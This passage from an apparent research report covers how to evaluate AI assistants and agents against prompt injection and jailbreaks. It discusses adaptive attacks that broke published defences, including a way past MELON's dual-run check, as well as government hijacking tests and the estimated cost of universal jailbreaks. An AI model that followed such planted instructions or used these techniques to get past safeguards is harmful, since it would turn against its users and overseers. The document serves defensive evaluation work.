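The argument for this view rests on parallels between models and people. In the 2026 persuasion study, all seven principles raised compliance in every model tested, a total of 21 combinations. Meincke and colleagues call this behaviour "parahuman" and suggest that it comes from training, because models learn from text in which people defer to experts and return favours, and then from human ratings that reward polite, cooperative answers. *Belief in Authority* (2026), in which models debated in assigned roles, found that experts and admired figures had more influence than holders of formal office, as social psychologists would expect.

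The case against calling this trust is that trust involves a judgement about the other party, such as that they know the subject or mean well, and some of the results don't seem to depend on any such judgement. One authority test from 2026 presented the person asking as a famous scientist who died decades ago. The model might have been playing along with the scene, but it had no reason to think she was really asking. Ye and colleagues' absurd justifications should also have put off anyone weighing a source's reliability.

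*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) concludes instead that models respond mainly to instructions about whom to follow, and much less to the signs of status that people notice. Giving one of two models better credentials produced a gap of only 6% in deference, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23), while telling the models whose judgement took precedence produced a gap of 35%. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) adds that models do not experience social approval or embarrassment as people do, so any deference must come from learned habits, instruction-following or an implicit estimate of who is reliable.

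An implicit estimate of reliability would be fairly close to human trust. Testers could look for such an estimate by discrediting the source. For example, they could give the assistant a list of the food safety office's real addresses and send the notice from a different one. If the assistant relies on who sent the notice, the attack should now work no better than a stranger's email. If it responds to the official style, the attack should work almost as well as before.

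Security engineers can protect the assistant without knowing what is happening inside the model. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses "trust inheritance" for cases where one part of a system accepts another part's output without an independent check. In that sense, an assistant trusts every email it acts on, and the remedy is to add the check.

### Varying the source and the form

Testers can separate these explanations by keeping the request fixed while varying who seems to be making it and how official it looks. For the catering assistant, the fixed request would be to mark the client's message as read and leave it out of the summary. The testers would put this request into four messages of similar length. The success rates below are invented.

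| Apparent sender | Casual message | Formal notice |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown person | 2% | 4% |
| Food safety office | 4% | 12% |

A test using only the casual message from a stranger would report 2%. Testers who changed one feature at a time would find that each adds two points, so they might expect 6% with both, which is half the real figure. They would need to test the full grid to see that the features reinforce each other.

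Small effects take many runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 4% and 8% at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 550 runs of each version, or 2,200 for the grid. Detecting the 10-point effect of authority in the 2026 study would take about 330 runs per version. Testers should also repeat the grid with several different requests, in case the result holds for only one of them.

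The formal version must not contain extra orders, or it will have the same flaw as Pangea's notices. The set should also include genuine official notices that the assistant ought to report. An assistant that ignored everything that looked official would do well against the attacks, but the caterer would miss her real registration deadline.

Harmless requests make such tests easier to run in large numbers. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) tests models with recommendations that seem to come from a leading scientific journal or a personal blog. A model can comply without producing anything dangerous, but one that follows a journal's advice on format might still refuse its advice to delete files.

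Official-sounding text may affect automatic judges as well as the models under test. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), which varies authority labels and peer agreement together, cites earlier evidence that source labels can change the verdicts of models used as judges. If the judge sees the official notice, its errors may vary with the feature being tested. Testers can avoid this by hiding the notice from the judge, as the Arena did with planted text.

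The same approach would work for measuring people's trust in an agent's report. Testers could give volunteers an agent that has made the same mistake each time, vary only how confident and professional its report sounds, and count how many volunteers check the log before accepting the report.

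## Why attackers change their methods

The testers choose all four messages in the grid in advance and send each one equally often. Once the rival caterer learned that the formal notice worked best, he would send only that, and his success rate would be about 12%, compared with the grid's average of 5.5%. If the developer then trained the assistant to distrust formal notices, the caterer would look for another approach.

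The argument that attackers will generally do this has five premises:

1. The attacker wants an outcome, such as a missed deadline or a stolen password, and doesn't mind which method produces it.
2. More than one method can produce it.
3. The attacker can see when a method fails.
4. Switching costs less than the outcome is worth.
5. The defender commits first, so the attacker chooses a method with the defence already in place.

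### The attacker's choice as a formula

Let *V* be what the outcome is worth to the attacker, *p*(*a*, *d*) the chance that method *a* succeeds against defence *d*, and *c*(*a*) the cost of one attempt. The attacker picks the method that maximises

*V* · *p*(*a*, *d*) − *c*(*a*)

and gives up if this is negative for every method. Call the chosen method *m*(*d*), since it depends on the defence. The defender needs to know *p*(*m*(*d*), *d*), the success rate of whatever the attacker will actually use. A test that always uses one method *f* measures *p*(*f*, *d*), which is the same number only if *f* is still the attacker's best choice once the defence is running.

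Suppose the outcome is worth 1,000 to the attacker. Method A costs 10 per attempt and method B costs 30. The table compares two invented defences, a narrow one that nearly eliminates A and a broad one that weakens both.

| | No defence | Narrow defence | Broad defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of A | 40% | 1% | 20% |
| Success rate of B | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Expected gain from A | 390 | 0 | 190 |
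| Expected gain from B | 220 | 220 | 170 |
| Method the attacker picks | A | B | A |
| Success rate in a fixed test of A | 40% | 1% | 20% |
| Actual success rate | 40% | 25% | 20% |

Against the narrow defence, the attacker switches to B, and success falls from 40% to 25%, while the fixed test shows a fall to 1%. The fixed test also ranks the defences in the wrong order, making the narrow one look twenty times as good as the broad one, which protects better.

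The narrow defence still helps. It cuts the attacker's expected gain from 390 to 220, and if B cost more than 250 per attempt, the attacker would give up, because B would lose money and A would only break even. Without the defence, A is profitable for any prize worth more than 25. With it, an attacker needs a prize above 120 to make a profit, using B. Attackers whose prizes fall between those values stop, so the same defence could protect a small firm almost completely but do little to deter a thief targeting a bank.

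The formula leaves out the one-off cost of learning a new method. If learning B cost 2,000, an attacker gaining 220 per attempt would need ten attempts to come out ahead. That would be worthwhile for a gang with thousands of targets but not for someone with only one. The same applies to the set-up cost of automated phishing.

### Other reasons why attacks change

A rise in one kind of attack doesn't show that attackers are adapting to a defence, because the text a system receives also changes for other reasons. In December, the caterer gets more messages about parties, and fraudsters send more fake delivery notices because more people are expecting parcels. The fraudsters would do this whatever filter she used. A developer can handle this kind of change by retraining the filter on recent mail. When attackers are adapting, retraining helps less, because the new filter gives them a reason to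 change again.

Attackers also change methods without a defence prompting them, when a new tool makes a method cheaper or more effective. They make the same calculation, but *p* or *c* changes in the formula while *d* does not.

Figures can also change because the developer has tuned the system to a test. If a developer keeps adjusting the assistant until a known list of attacks fails, *p*(*f*, *d*) falls to nearly zero, but an attacker who has never seen the list might notice no difference.

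Good evidence that attackers have adapted would consist of a dated change in a defence, a later change of method by the same attackers, and a comparison with attackers who didn't face the new defence. Companies that investigate attacks can rarely supply all three.

### Attackers who never optimise

Much academic work on fooling machine learning assumes an attacker who can compute gradients, which show how each small change to an input would alter a model's output. Computing them normally requires access to the model's internals. Apruzzese and colleagues object to this assumption in a paper titled *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They worked with people in industry and could not identify a single attacker who computed gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

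*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the point to programs that look for intrusions in network traffic. An outsider can't see inside such a program or send it test queries, so the practical attacks are simple changes that need no knowledge of the model.

A related objection concerns the first premise. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, mostly from a catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE. Some would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted. Academics carried out others without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to. In cases like these the method was itself the goal, so somebody who wants to publish a way of fooling a particular model won't switch to stealing a password.

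These findings are strong evidence against the picture of the attacker as a mathematical optimiser, but the five premises only need someone who notices a failure and tries something else. Nasr and colleagues note that skilled people using trial and error routinely outperform automated attacks on language models. They also recall that when developers first added a line to their instructions to switch a feature off, users soon learned to add a line switching it back on, which required no gradients.

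The formula also predicts that attackers will reuse cheap methods as long as they remain profitable. An attacker who gains 390 per attempt from A has no reason to consider B. Watching attackers repeat simple tricks against weakly defended systems therefore reveals little about what they would do if those tricks stopped working.

The objection does hold for attackers who know only one method. A person who bought a ready-made kit for A may keep using it at a 1% success rate without realizing that it is no longer worthwhile. Suppose 100 attackers make one attempt each against the narrow defence, and half of them know B and switch to it. Those 50 succeed 12.5 times on average and the others 0.5 times, for a total of 13. The fixed test predicts 1, and a test that assumes everyone switches predicts 25. To choose between these figures, a defender needs to know how many of the attackers can switch.

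### Displacement and deterrence

Criminologists use the term *displacement* for blocked crime that moves to another place, time, target or method. Their reviews of crime-prevention projects find that displacement is usually partial, so preventing a hundred burglaries on one street causes fewer than a hundred elsewhere. If attacks on AI systems behave the same way, the move from A to B in the example is too pessimistic, because some attackers would stop instead of switching.

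Much of that research concerns physical crime, where moving takes effort. A burglar has to travel to another street and learn its residents' habits. Someone sending email can switch targets with little effort, and a model can rewrite the message in seconds. This suggests that displacement is more complete online, but the inference rests on the effort involved, and nobody has established how large the difference is. Displacement to another method is also hard to count, because the blocked attack and its replacement may show up in different companies' records.

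Defenders can also deter attackers by raising *c*, for example through the risk of punishment. If method B carried a 5% chance of a penalty that the attacker counts as a loss of 5,000, the expected cost of each attempt would rise by 250, from 30 to 280. That is above the limit of 250, so the attacker would give up even though B still worked a quarter of the time. A test that measures only success rates would miss this benefit. The penalty would do little to deter attackers whose own government protects them.

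### Slow or hidden feedback

The third premise is weakest when the attacker has few attempts and can't see the result. The rival caterer can't see the owner's mailbox, and he won't know until Friday whether she missed her deadline. If she did, he still won't be able to tell which of his five messages worked, or whether she just forgot.

How quickly an attacker notices a new defence depends on how well the old method worked. If it succeeded 40% of the time, six failures in a row would happen by chance only about 5% of the time, so the attacker would soon suspect something. If it succeeded 4% of the time, it would take 74 consecutive failures to be equally suspicious. A fraudster who sends thousands of messages reaches that number within a day, but someone who makes only a few attempts never does.

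Attackers can also get feedback before they approach a victim. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a May report on how hackers use AI, describes groups testing AI tools on deliberately vulnerable practice systems. This practice shows whether a method works in general, but not whether it will get past a particular victim's filters. Attacks on computer networks give faster feedback than attacks on people, since a server either lets the intruder in or returns an error.

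### Who moves first

The fifth premise concerns a single attack, in which the victim's filters and passwords are already in place when the attacker chooses how to proceed. Some practitioners would dispute it. Higgins, a reporter for IT Brew, cites John Cannava, chief information officer of the security company Ping Identity, as saying that attackers have "first mover advantage". But Cannava is talking about adopting new technology. Attackers have fewer rules to follow, so they can use a new AI tool while companies are still deciding whether to approve it. Attackers can have both advantages, which is worse for the defender than either alone.

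The premise that the attacker moves second is weaker when a defender can respond during the attack. If a security team notices an intruder and changes the locks, the intruder has to choose another method, perhaps with less time.

### Attackers who get around bans and blocks

The clearest field evidence concerns attackers' access to AI models. Companies ban accounts they catch misusing their models, and Google Threat Intelligence Group describes several ways attackers get around the bans. UNC6201, a China-linked group, tried to use a public script that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another, UNC5673, used software that pools accounts with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so losing one account matters less.

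Google's researchers inferred the attackers' motive from the tools they observed. They think attackers automate registration to shield malicious work from bans, which is plausible. But they also note that pooling lets attackers share costs and that attackers use the cancelled accounts to exploit free trials, so someone who had never faced a ban might use the same tools to save money.

Another China-linked group broke into North American research institutions to steal AI research. According to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen*, a German account of Google's September 2026 report, the group also set up open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the victims' cloud systems to get around blocks on commercial models. If that was the reason, the blocks pushed the group to other models but didn't stop it from using AI. Saving money is again another possible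 motive, because the victims were paying for the computing.

Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google's researchers consider the price of premium models and powerful computers one of the main barriers to criminal use of AI. Some attackers lower this cost by stealing access. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), on Google's November report, describes break-ins where attackers ran up more than $100,000 in AI charges in a day on a victim's account. Underground shops resell stolen access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. In the formula, theft reduces *c* for the attacker by passing the cost to someone else.

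The same November report includes a rare case where the attackers wrote down their reason. In August 2026 Google investigated a platform for automated political influence campaigns. Its operators had told the models to use local slang and make deliberate typing errors so that the text would not sound automated. They also added grain and uneven lighting to generated images to make them look like phone snapshots. A separate contractor had new accounts scroll and browse like ordinary users before posting campaign messages. The investigators could see what the operators were trying to evade, but not whether they succeeded. The case also complicates the advice to look out for suspiciously polished text, since operators can easily tell a model to write less polished text.

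### Software that chooses its own method

Some attackers have built the choice of method into their software. VoidLink, a set of hacking tools for cloud systems, checks which security products a machine is running and adjusts its behaviour to avoid them, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026). This feature implements the formula's *m*(*d*). It shows that the developers expected to meet different defences, but not how often anyone has used it or whether it works.

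The same caution applies to Google's broader claims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) announced a "new operational phase" of AI abuse, with tools that change their behaviour while running. The May 2026 report described much of this work as "often experimental". One of its examples is PromptSpy, an Android backdoor (a hidden way into a device) whose operators can replace its control server and its access to Google's AI model after installation. Google concludes that the developers expected to be blocked. That seems a fair reading, though ordinary maintenance would be another reason to make these parts replaceable.

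By November 2026 Google had reported that attackers were using publicly available AI security-testing tools against real organisations, and that these tools change tactics according to what the target sends back. It had also found a server whose operator used AI to compare software before and after a security fix, work out the flaw and attack it without supervision. In September Google had said that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack. The researchers add that the tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch, so they adapt better to defences that block them than to defences that detect them.

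### Trends with several explanations

Other reports show which methods are becoming more or less common, but not why. Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (2026) reports the security company CrowdStrike's figures on vishing, in which a caller poses as, for example, the IT help desk. Intrusions that began this way rose 134% between 2024 and 2025, then doubled in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months. Email filters may have improved, leading attackers to switch to phone calls, which the filters don't cover. But attackers may instead have turned to vishing because they found it profitable.

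CrowdStrike also counted about 4% more intrusions of all kinds over the past year. Vishing may have replaced other methods, but the total would also have risen by 4% if vishing had started at 4% of intrusions and doubled while nothing else changed. CrowdStrike also found that 82% of attacks in 2025 used no malware, as reported in The Hacker News' *ThreatsDay Bulletin* (2026), and describes an enduring shift towards stolen passwords and legitimate tools. But a single year's share can't show a shift, and a company that sells detection sees mainly the attackers who target its own customers. Francia and colleagues conclude that industry reports on phishing count such different things that nobody can reliably say whether phishing is becoming more targeted.

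In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted what the account holders had asked Claude to do into the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and compared the first half of that period with the second.

| Activity | Change between the two halves |
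|---|---|
| Finding accounts inside a victim's network | +8.9% |
| Automated theft of data | +6.2% |
| Phishing | −8.6% |
| Building hacking tools | −12% |

Guru and colleagues call this a "subtle directional shift" and say that the most common techniques hardly changed. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter version for general readers, concludes more firmly that attackers are increasingly using AI in the later stages of their attacks.

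Several other things could explain the same numbers. The models improved during the year, which would make them more useful for difficult work inside a network. People who wanted phishing emails may have moved to models with fewer restrictions, disappearing from Anthropic's records without giving up phishing. Anthropic may also have become better at spotting certain activities. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of another trend, a rise from 33% to 56% in the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher. The sample contains only people Anthropic caught and had detailed records on, so the attackers who adapted best to its safeguards are probably missing.

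Google's May report says that attackers had not found a breakthrough way past the core safeguards of leading models and were "instead" attacking the software around them. In March 2026, for example, a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects applications to models from several companies. This attack fits the first premise well, because stolen access keys are worth the same however a thief gets them. But "instead" implies that the attackers had tried the models first, and Google's account of TeamPCP doesn't show that they had.

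North Korean hackers changed their methods more visibly. Google reported in November that during 2026, besides using AI to get jobs at Western companies under false identities, they began using it to break into companies. Members of one suspected group posed as recruiters and, once inside, altered the settings of developers' coding agents so that starting the agent installed a backdoor. Google observed this change but names no defence that prompted it. Employers may have become better at spotting fake applicants, or coding agents may have become common enough to be worth attacking.

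### Evidence that methods stay the same

Much of the field evidence suggests that attackers' methods have changed little. Google's November report says that the mechanics of intrusions "remain the same" and that attackers still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched software. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, says that attackers are mostly going after known problems, only faster and on a larger scale. Ankura (2026), a consultancy, summarises two intrusions in which attackers used AI, neither of which involved new malware or a previously unknown flaw. In one, the attacker took control of much of a large cloud system within about 72 hours of first getting in, mostly by using each set of stolen passwords to find the next.

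This counts against the claim that attackers constantly invent new methods. It counts less against the five premises, because an attacker whose old method still works has no reason to change. CrowdStrike reports that in the first half of 2026, 88% of the attacks it saw on flaws with published attack code came within 48 hours of the code's release. As long as many organisations take longer than that to install a fix, the old approach will keep working against them.

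Attackers mostly change what is easiest for them to change. The security analyst David Bianco described this pattern in 2013 as the "Pyramid of Pain", which TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary* summarises. At the bottom are things an attacker can replace in minutes, such as an internet address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, so blocking these barely affects the attacker. At the top are techniques an attacker has spent years learning, and blocking one can force a change in the whole operation.

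In the field evidence, attackers replaced accounts, addresses, wording and file fingerprints, while their underlying techniques changed slowly. Language models make these replacements even easier, since they can produce a new variant of a message or program at will. They may also make it easier to change technique. Guru and colleagues found that the median account holder used Claude for 16 different techniques, a range they say might have indicated a well-resourced group five years ago.

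For the catering assistant, a filter that recognises the rival's exact wording sits at the bottom of the pyramid, and he can defeat it by rephrasing. If the assistant needed the owner's approval to mark messages as read, rewording the command would not be enough. The rival would have to persuade her to approve it, keep the message out of the summary some other way, or deceive her directly, perhaps by phoning and pretending to be the client.

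## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts

If testers keep resending the rival caterer's original message to a filter that recognises its wording, the filter will get a perfect score. To test it adaptively, they need someone to play the rival after the filter has blocked him. They tell this person how the filter works and which messages it stops, then count how many tries it takes to get a message through.

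### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers in image recognition met this problem first. Slight changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and in the 2010s researchers published many defences against these altered pictures, known as adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues recount that variants of simple, well-known attacks regularly broke these defences, including ones that top conferences had accepted.

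In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained one common reason why weak defences can look secure. Many attacks on images follow the gradient, and some defences merely made the gradient useless. The usual attack then got stuck, but an attacker who estimated the gradient another way could still fool the classifier. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues broke a further group of defences by designing an attack for each, although the defences' designers had tried adaptive tests themselves. Adding a program to detect altered images didn't help much either, because an attacker can fool the classifier and the detector together, and Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods in 2017.

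Training a classifier on new attacks generated throughout training protected it against attacks of that kind, while training on a fixed set of attacks did not.

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot most of this when they moved on to language models. Designers of defences now mostly replay published lists of attacks, or run a general-purpose automated attack with a small budget and without tuning it to the defence. Language models are also harder to test than image classifiers. An algorithm that uses little compute finds attacks on image classifiers better than any person can, but people are still better than algorithms at finding attacks on language models, so a thorough test needs both people and algorithms.

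### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested this argument on twelve published defences, using four kinds of attacker. All four repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each came to causing the harmful outcome, and uses the most promising to produce the next batch. In the researchers' view, a defence that fails against any version of this loop is not robust.

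The first kind of attacker uses gradients. The researchers found it unreliable on text, so they used it against only one defence. For the reinforcement-learning attacker, they gave a language model the methods section of the paper describing the defence, then trained it on the scores of its own attempts. In the search attack, another language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries to the target per test case. The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

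The researchers tested each defence only against the attackers they thought most likely to beat it. They tested most of the prompt-injection defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated offices from ETH Zurich in which an agent handles tasks such as email, travel and workplace chat.

| Type of defence | Defence | Best automated result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting | above 95% |
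| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A secret check the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| | MELON | 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

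Nasr and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the defences. They followed each original paper's test where they could, so the 98% for RPO is the rate at which jailbreaks drew out harmful answers, while the 71% for PIGuard is the rate at which planted text made an agent take a harmful action. The attackers also differed. The table supports only the conclusion that each defence was much weaker than its published test had suggested.

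### What the static tests had missed

Spotlighting marks parts of the text with special symbols so that the model can tell who wrote each part. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues found success rates as low as 1% against these defences with AgentDojo's static attacks, and above 95% with the search attack. Their results for individual models are more mixed, as the table shows for Spotlighting.

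| Model | Static attack, no defence | Static attack, Spotlighting | Search attack, no defence | Search attack, Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama already trained to resist planted instructions. Even without Spotlighting, the static attack worked on it only 5% of the time, so most of the apparent security came from the model and the weakness of the attack rather than from Spotlighting.

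The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without Spotlighting, so a static test couldn't have measured any benefit. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time without the defence and 47% with it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences of this type add no robustness, which seems right for the other three models but too strong for this one. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large on 80 test cases, but the researchers say results vary a lot between runs of the search, so a second run might have narrowed it.

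The filters also stopped the agent from completing legitimate tasks. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's tasks without a defence and 39% with either the Protect AI filter or PIGuard. A filter that blocks half of an agent's legitimate work will also block some attacks, so a paper that reports only the blocked attacks makes a poor filter look good.

MELON is easier to beat when the attacker knows how it works. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent tries to take the same actions anyway, since only planted text could have caused them. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 without any information about this design. When the researchers gave it full information, it found texts that take effect in only one of the two runs, and succeeded 95% of the time.

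The human participants, as a group, did better than the search. On the 29 combinations of model, defence and task that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69% with its 800 queries. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

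Success rates per submission were less informative. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7% when Spotlighting was on. Spotlighting probably didn't weaken the model. Participants didn't know whether a defence was running, and they may have attacked the defended version with texts that had already worked elsewhere. MELON cut the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%, but people still found 69 successful attacks on MELON across the models.

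Automatic scoring was also unreliable, because the reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes learned to raise its score without succeeding in the attack, for instance by repeating a phrase until the target echoed it. The researchers therefore checked every success by hand, and in the competition, human judges ruled on disputed submissions.

### Whether real attackers could afford this

Few fraudsters have a cluster of processors, the research paper describing a filter, and access to the filter's confidence scores. A defence that fails against an attacker with all three might still stop nearly everyone who will ever attack the caterer, in which case the high attack success rates would be a poor measure of her risk.

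Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They follow the cryptographic principle, dating back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a defender should assume the enemy knows how the system works. They accept defences that rely on the attacker's limited computing power, as modern ciphers do, but only if breaking them would take more computing power than exists.

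Their own data support a stronger reply, that the large budget was mostly unnecessary in the cases where the search succeeded. In those cases, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. Without a defence, it was 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 for GPT-5 Mini. The highest figure, 110, was for GPT-5 Mini with MELON. A person could type that many attempts in a day or two.

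A poorer attacker would lack the feedback that the search attack got after every query, which showed what the agent had done and, with filters, the filter's suspicion score. If the rival caterer can open an account with the same assistant, he can get most of this feedback by attacking his own account. If the owner's assistant is a private system, he can send five emails and gets no replies, so the adaptive figure greatly overstates his chances. Nasr and colleagues concede that filters are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. A static test may be the better guide for such attackers, so there is a case for publishing both numbers and saying which attacker each describes.

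### Success over many tries

Reporting results by attack budget settles part of this disagreement, because readers can look up the result for the attacker they have in mind. The table gives the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, for the Arena's strongest and weakest models, whose attack success rates per attempt (*p*) were 0.5% and 8.5%.

| Tries | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 8.5% |
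|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 58.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% | over 99.9% |

The weaker model is 17 times as likely to fail as the stronger one when the attacker has one try, but only about two and a half times as likely when the attacker has a hundred. Relying on either model against a persistent attacker is a serious problem.

Real tries are not independent, though, so the formula's answer can be too high or too low. It is too high when targets differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance per try in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average rate is 0.5%, but a hundred tries at one randomly chosen scenario produce a success only about 10% of the time, because the attack cannot work in nine of the ten scenarios.

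The answer is too low when the attacker learns. Suppose instead that the attacker starts with a 0.5% chance of success on each try, and after 20 failures finds a method that works 5% of the time. The chance of success within 100 tries is then about 98.5%. Nasr and colleagues saw something like this when they attacked Data Sentinel, which hides a secret phrase and checks whether the model can still repeat it. Their reinforcement-learning attacker made no progress at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and improved very quickly.

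A success rate of 0.5% on the first attempt is compatible with anything from 10% to nearly 99% after a hundred attempts, so testers have to run all hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against that model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The lower measured rates suggest that some targets resisted every attack in the test, but an attacker who can choose among targets will look for the ones that didn't.

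The same three numbers have also been reported with different settings. The Decoder attributes them to a general prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, while VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* places them in coding environments and describes an adaptive campaign. One of Anthropic's system cards puts a Gray Swan benchmark for tool use and tests against adaptive attackers in separate sections, so the two accounts may have mixed up different tests. If the attempts came from a saved collection, the 63% doesn't measure how well an attacker could learn.

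### The US government's hijacking tests

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, compares old attacks with new ones in a small, clear demonstration. CAISI uses "hijacking" to mean the effect of a planted instruction on an agent. Its staff tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks and much better than the previous version.

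Red teamers from CAISI and AISI then wrote attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on the rest, so that an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated settings, travel, chat and banking, without being adapted to them. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the setting they are targeting.

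A developer who had tested both versions of Claude with the old attacks would have correctly reported an improvement. The 81% doesn't contradict that, since CAISI did not publish a comparable effort against the older version. But the developer could not have said from those tests how secure the newer version was.

CAISI also measured the effect of repetition by trying attacks 25 times each. The attacks aimed at five harmful outcomes, ranging from an innocuous email to a stranger to a theft of files followed by a ransom demand. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every outcome had a 57% chance on each independent try, at least one of the 25 tries would almost certainly have succeeded, so the outcomes must have differed a great deal in difficulty. CAISI's breakdown confirms this, and CAISI recommends reporting each outcome separately. The theft of files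 had a low success rate, but a single success would do far more damage than many stray emails. Running a malicious program on the user's computer had both a high success rate and serious consequences.

CAISI sent the same attack each time and relied on the model's randomness. An attacker who rewrote the text between tries might have had a success rate above 80%. But an owner who noticed the first odd email might have stopped the attacker well before the twenty-fifth try.

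### Measuring a defence in hours or dollars

When attackers always get through eventually, the success rate no longer distinguishes good defences from bad ones, but testers can measure how much work the attack took. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on systems released six months apart. AISI's red teamers were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, one method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. On the first system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a technique that was already public. The second system took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new technique.

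AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail result would not have distinguished the two systems. The hours show that the developers' extra layers of protection had some effect. But each figure comes from a single search by one skilled team, and luck affects how long a search takes. If search times were as random as the wait for a radioactive atom to decay, the times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation here because the second system required a new technique. AISI also expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours.

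The effort a jailbreak takes depends heavily on what the attacker is asking for. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of AISI's staff, contrasts five hours for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer who advertised the longer time would be describing its strongest defence. Expert hours may also become outdated as a measure of effort, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and a program can run unattended.

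An attacker's effort can also be measured in money, which works for both people and programs. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic components, used software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks or chemistry, then estimated the cost of finding one.

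| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that covers every area, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, estimated above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, estimated above $14,000 |

A cost estimate, unlike a percentage, lets a defender compare what an attack would cost with what the attacker would gain from it. But these estimates assume somebody using FAR.AI's toolkit with little effort. FAR.AI says that for some models an expert's involvement multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten, and it held some attacks back from the test. The $14,000 estimate therefore applies to this toolkit, and an expert with a new idea might spend much less, as AISI's experts did when they found a universal jailbreak in a working day.

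### What the 2026 system cards report

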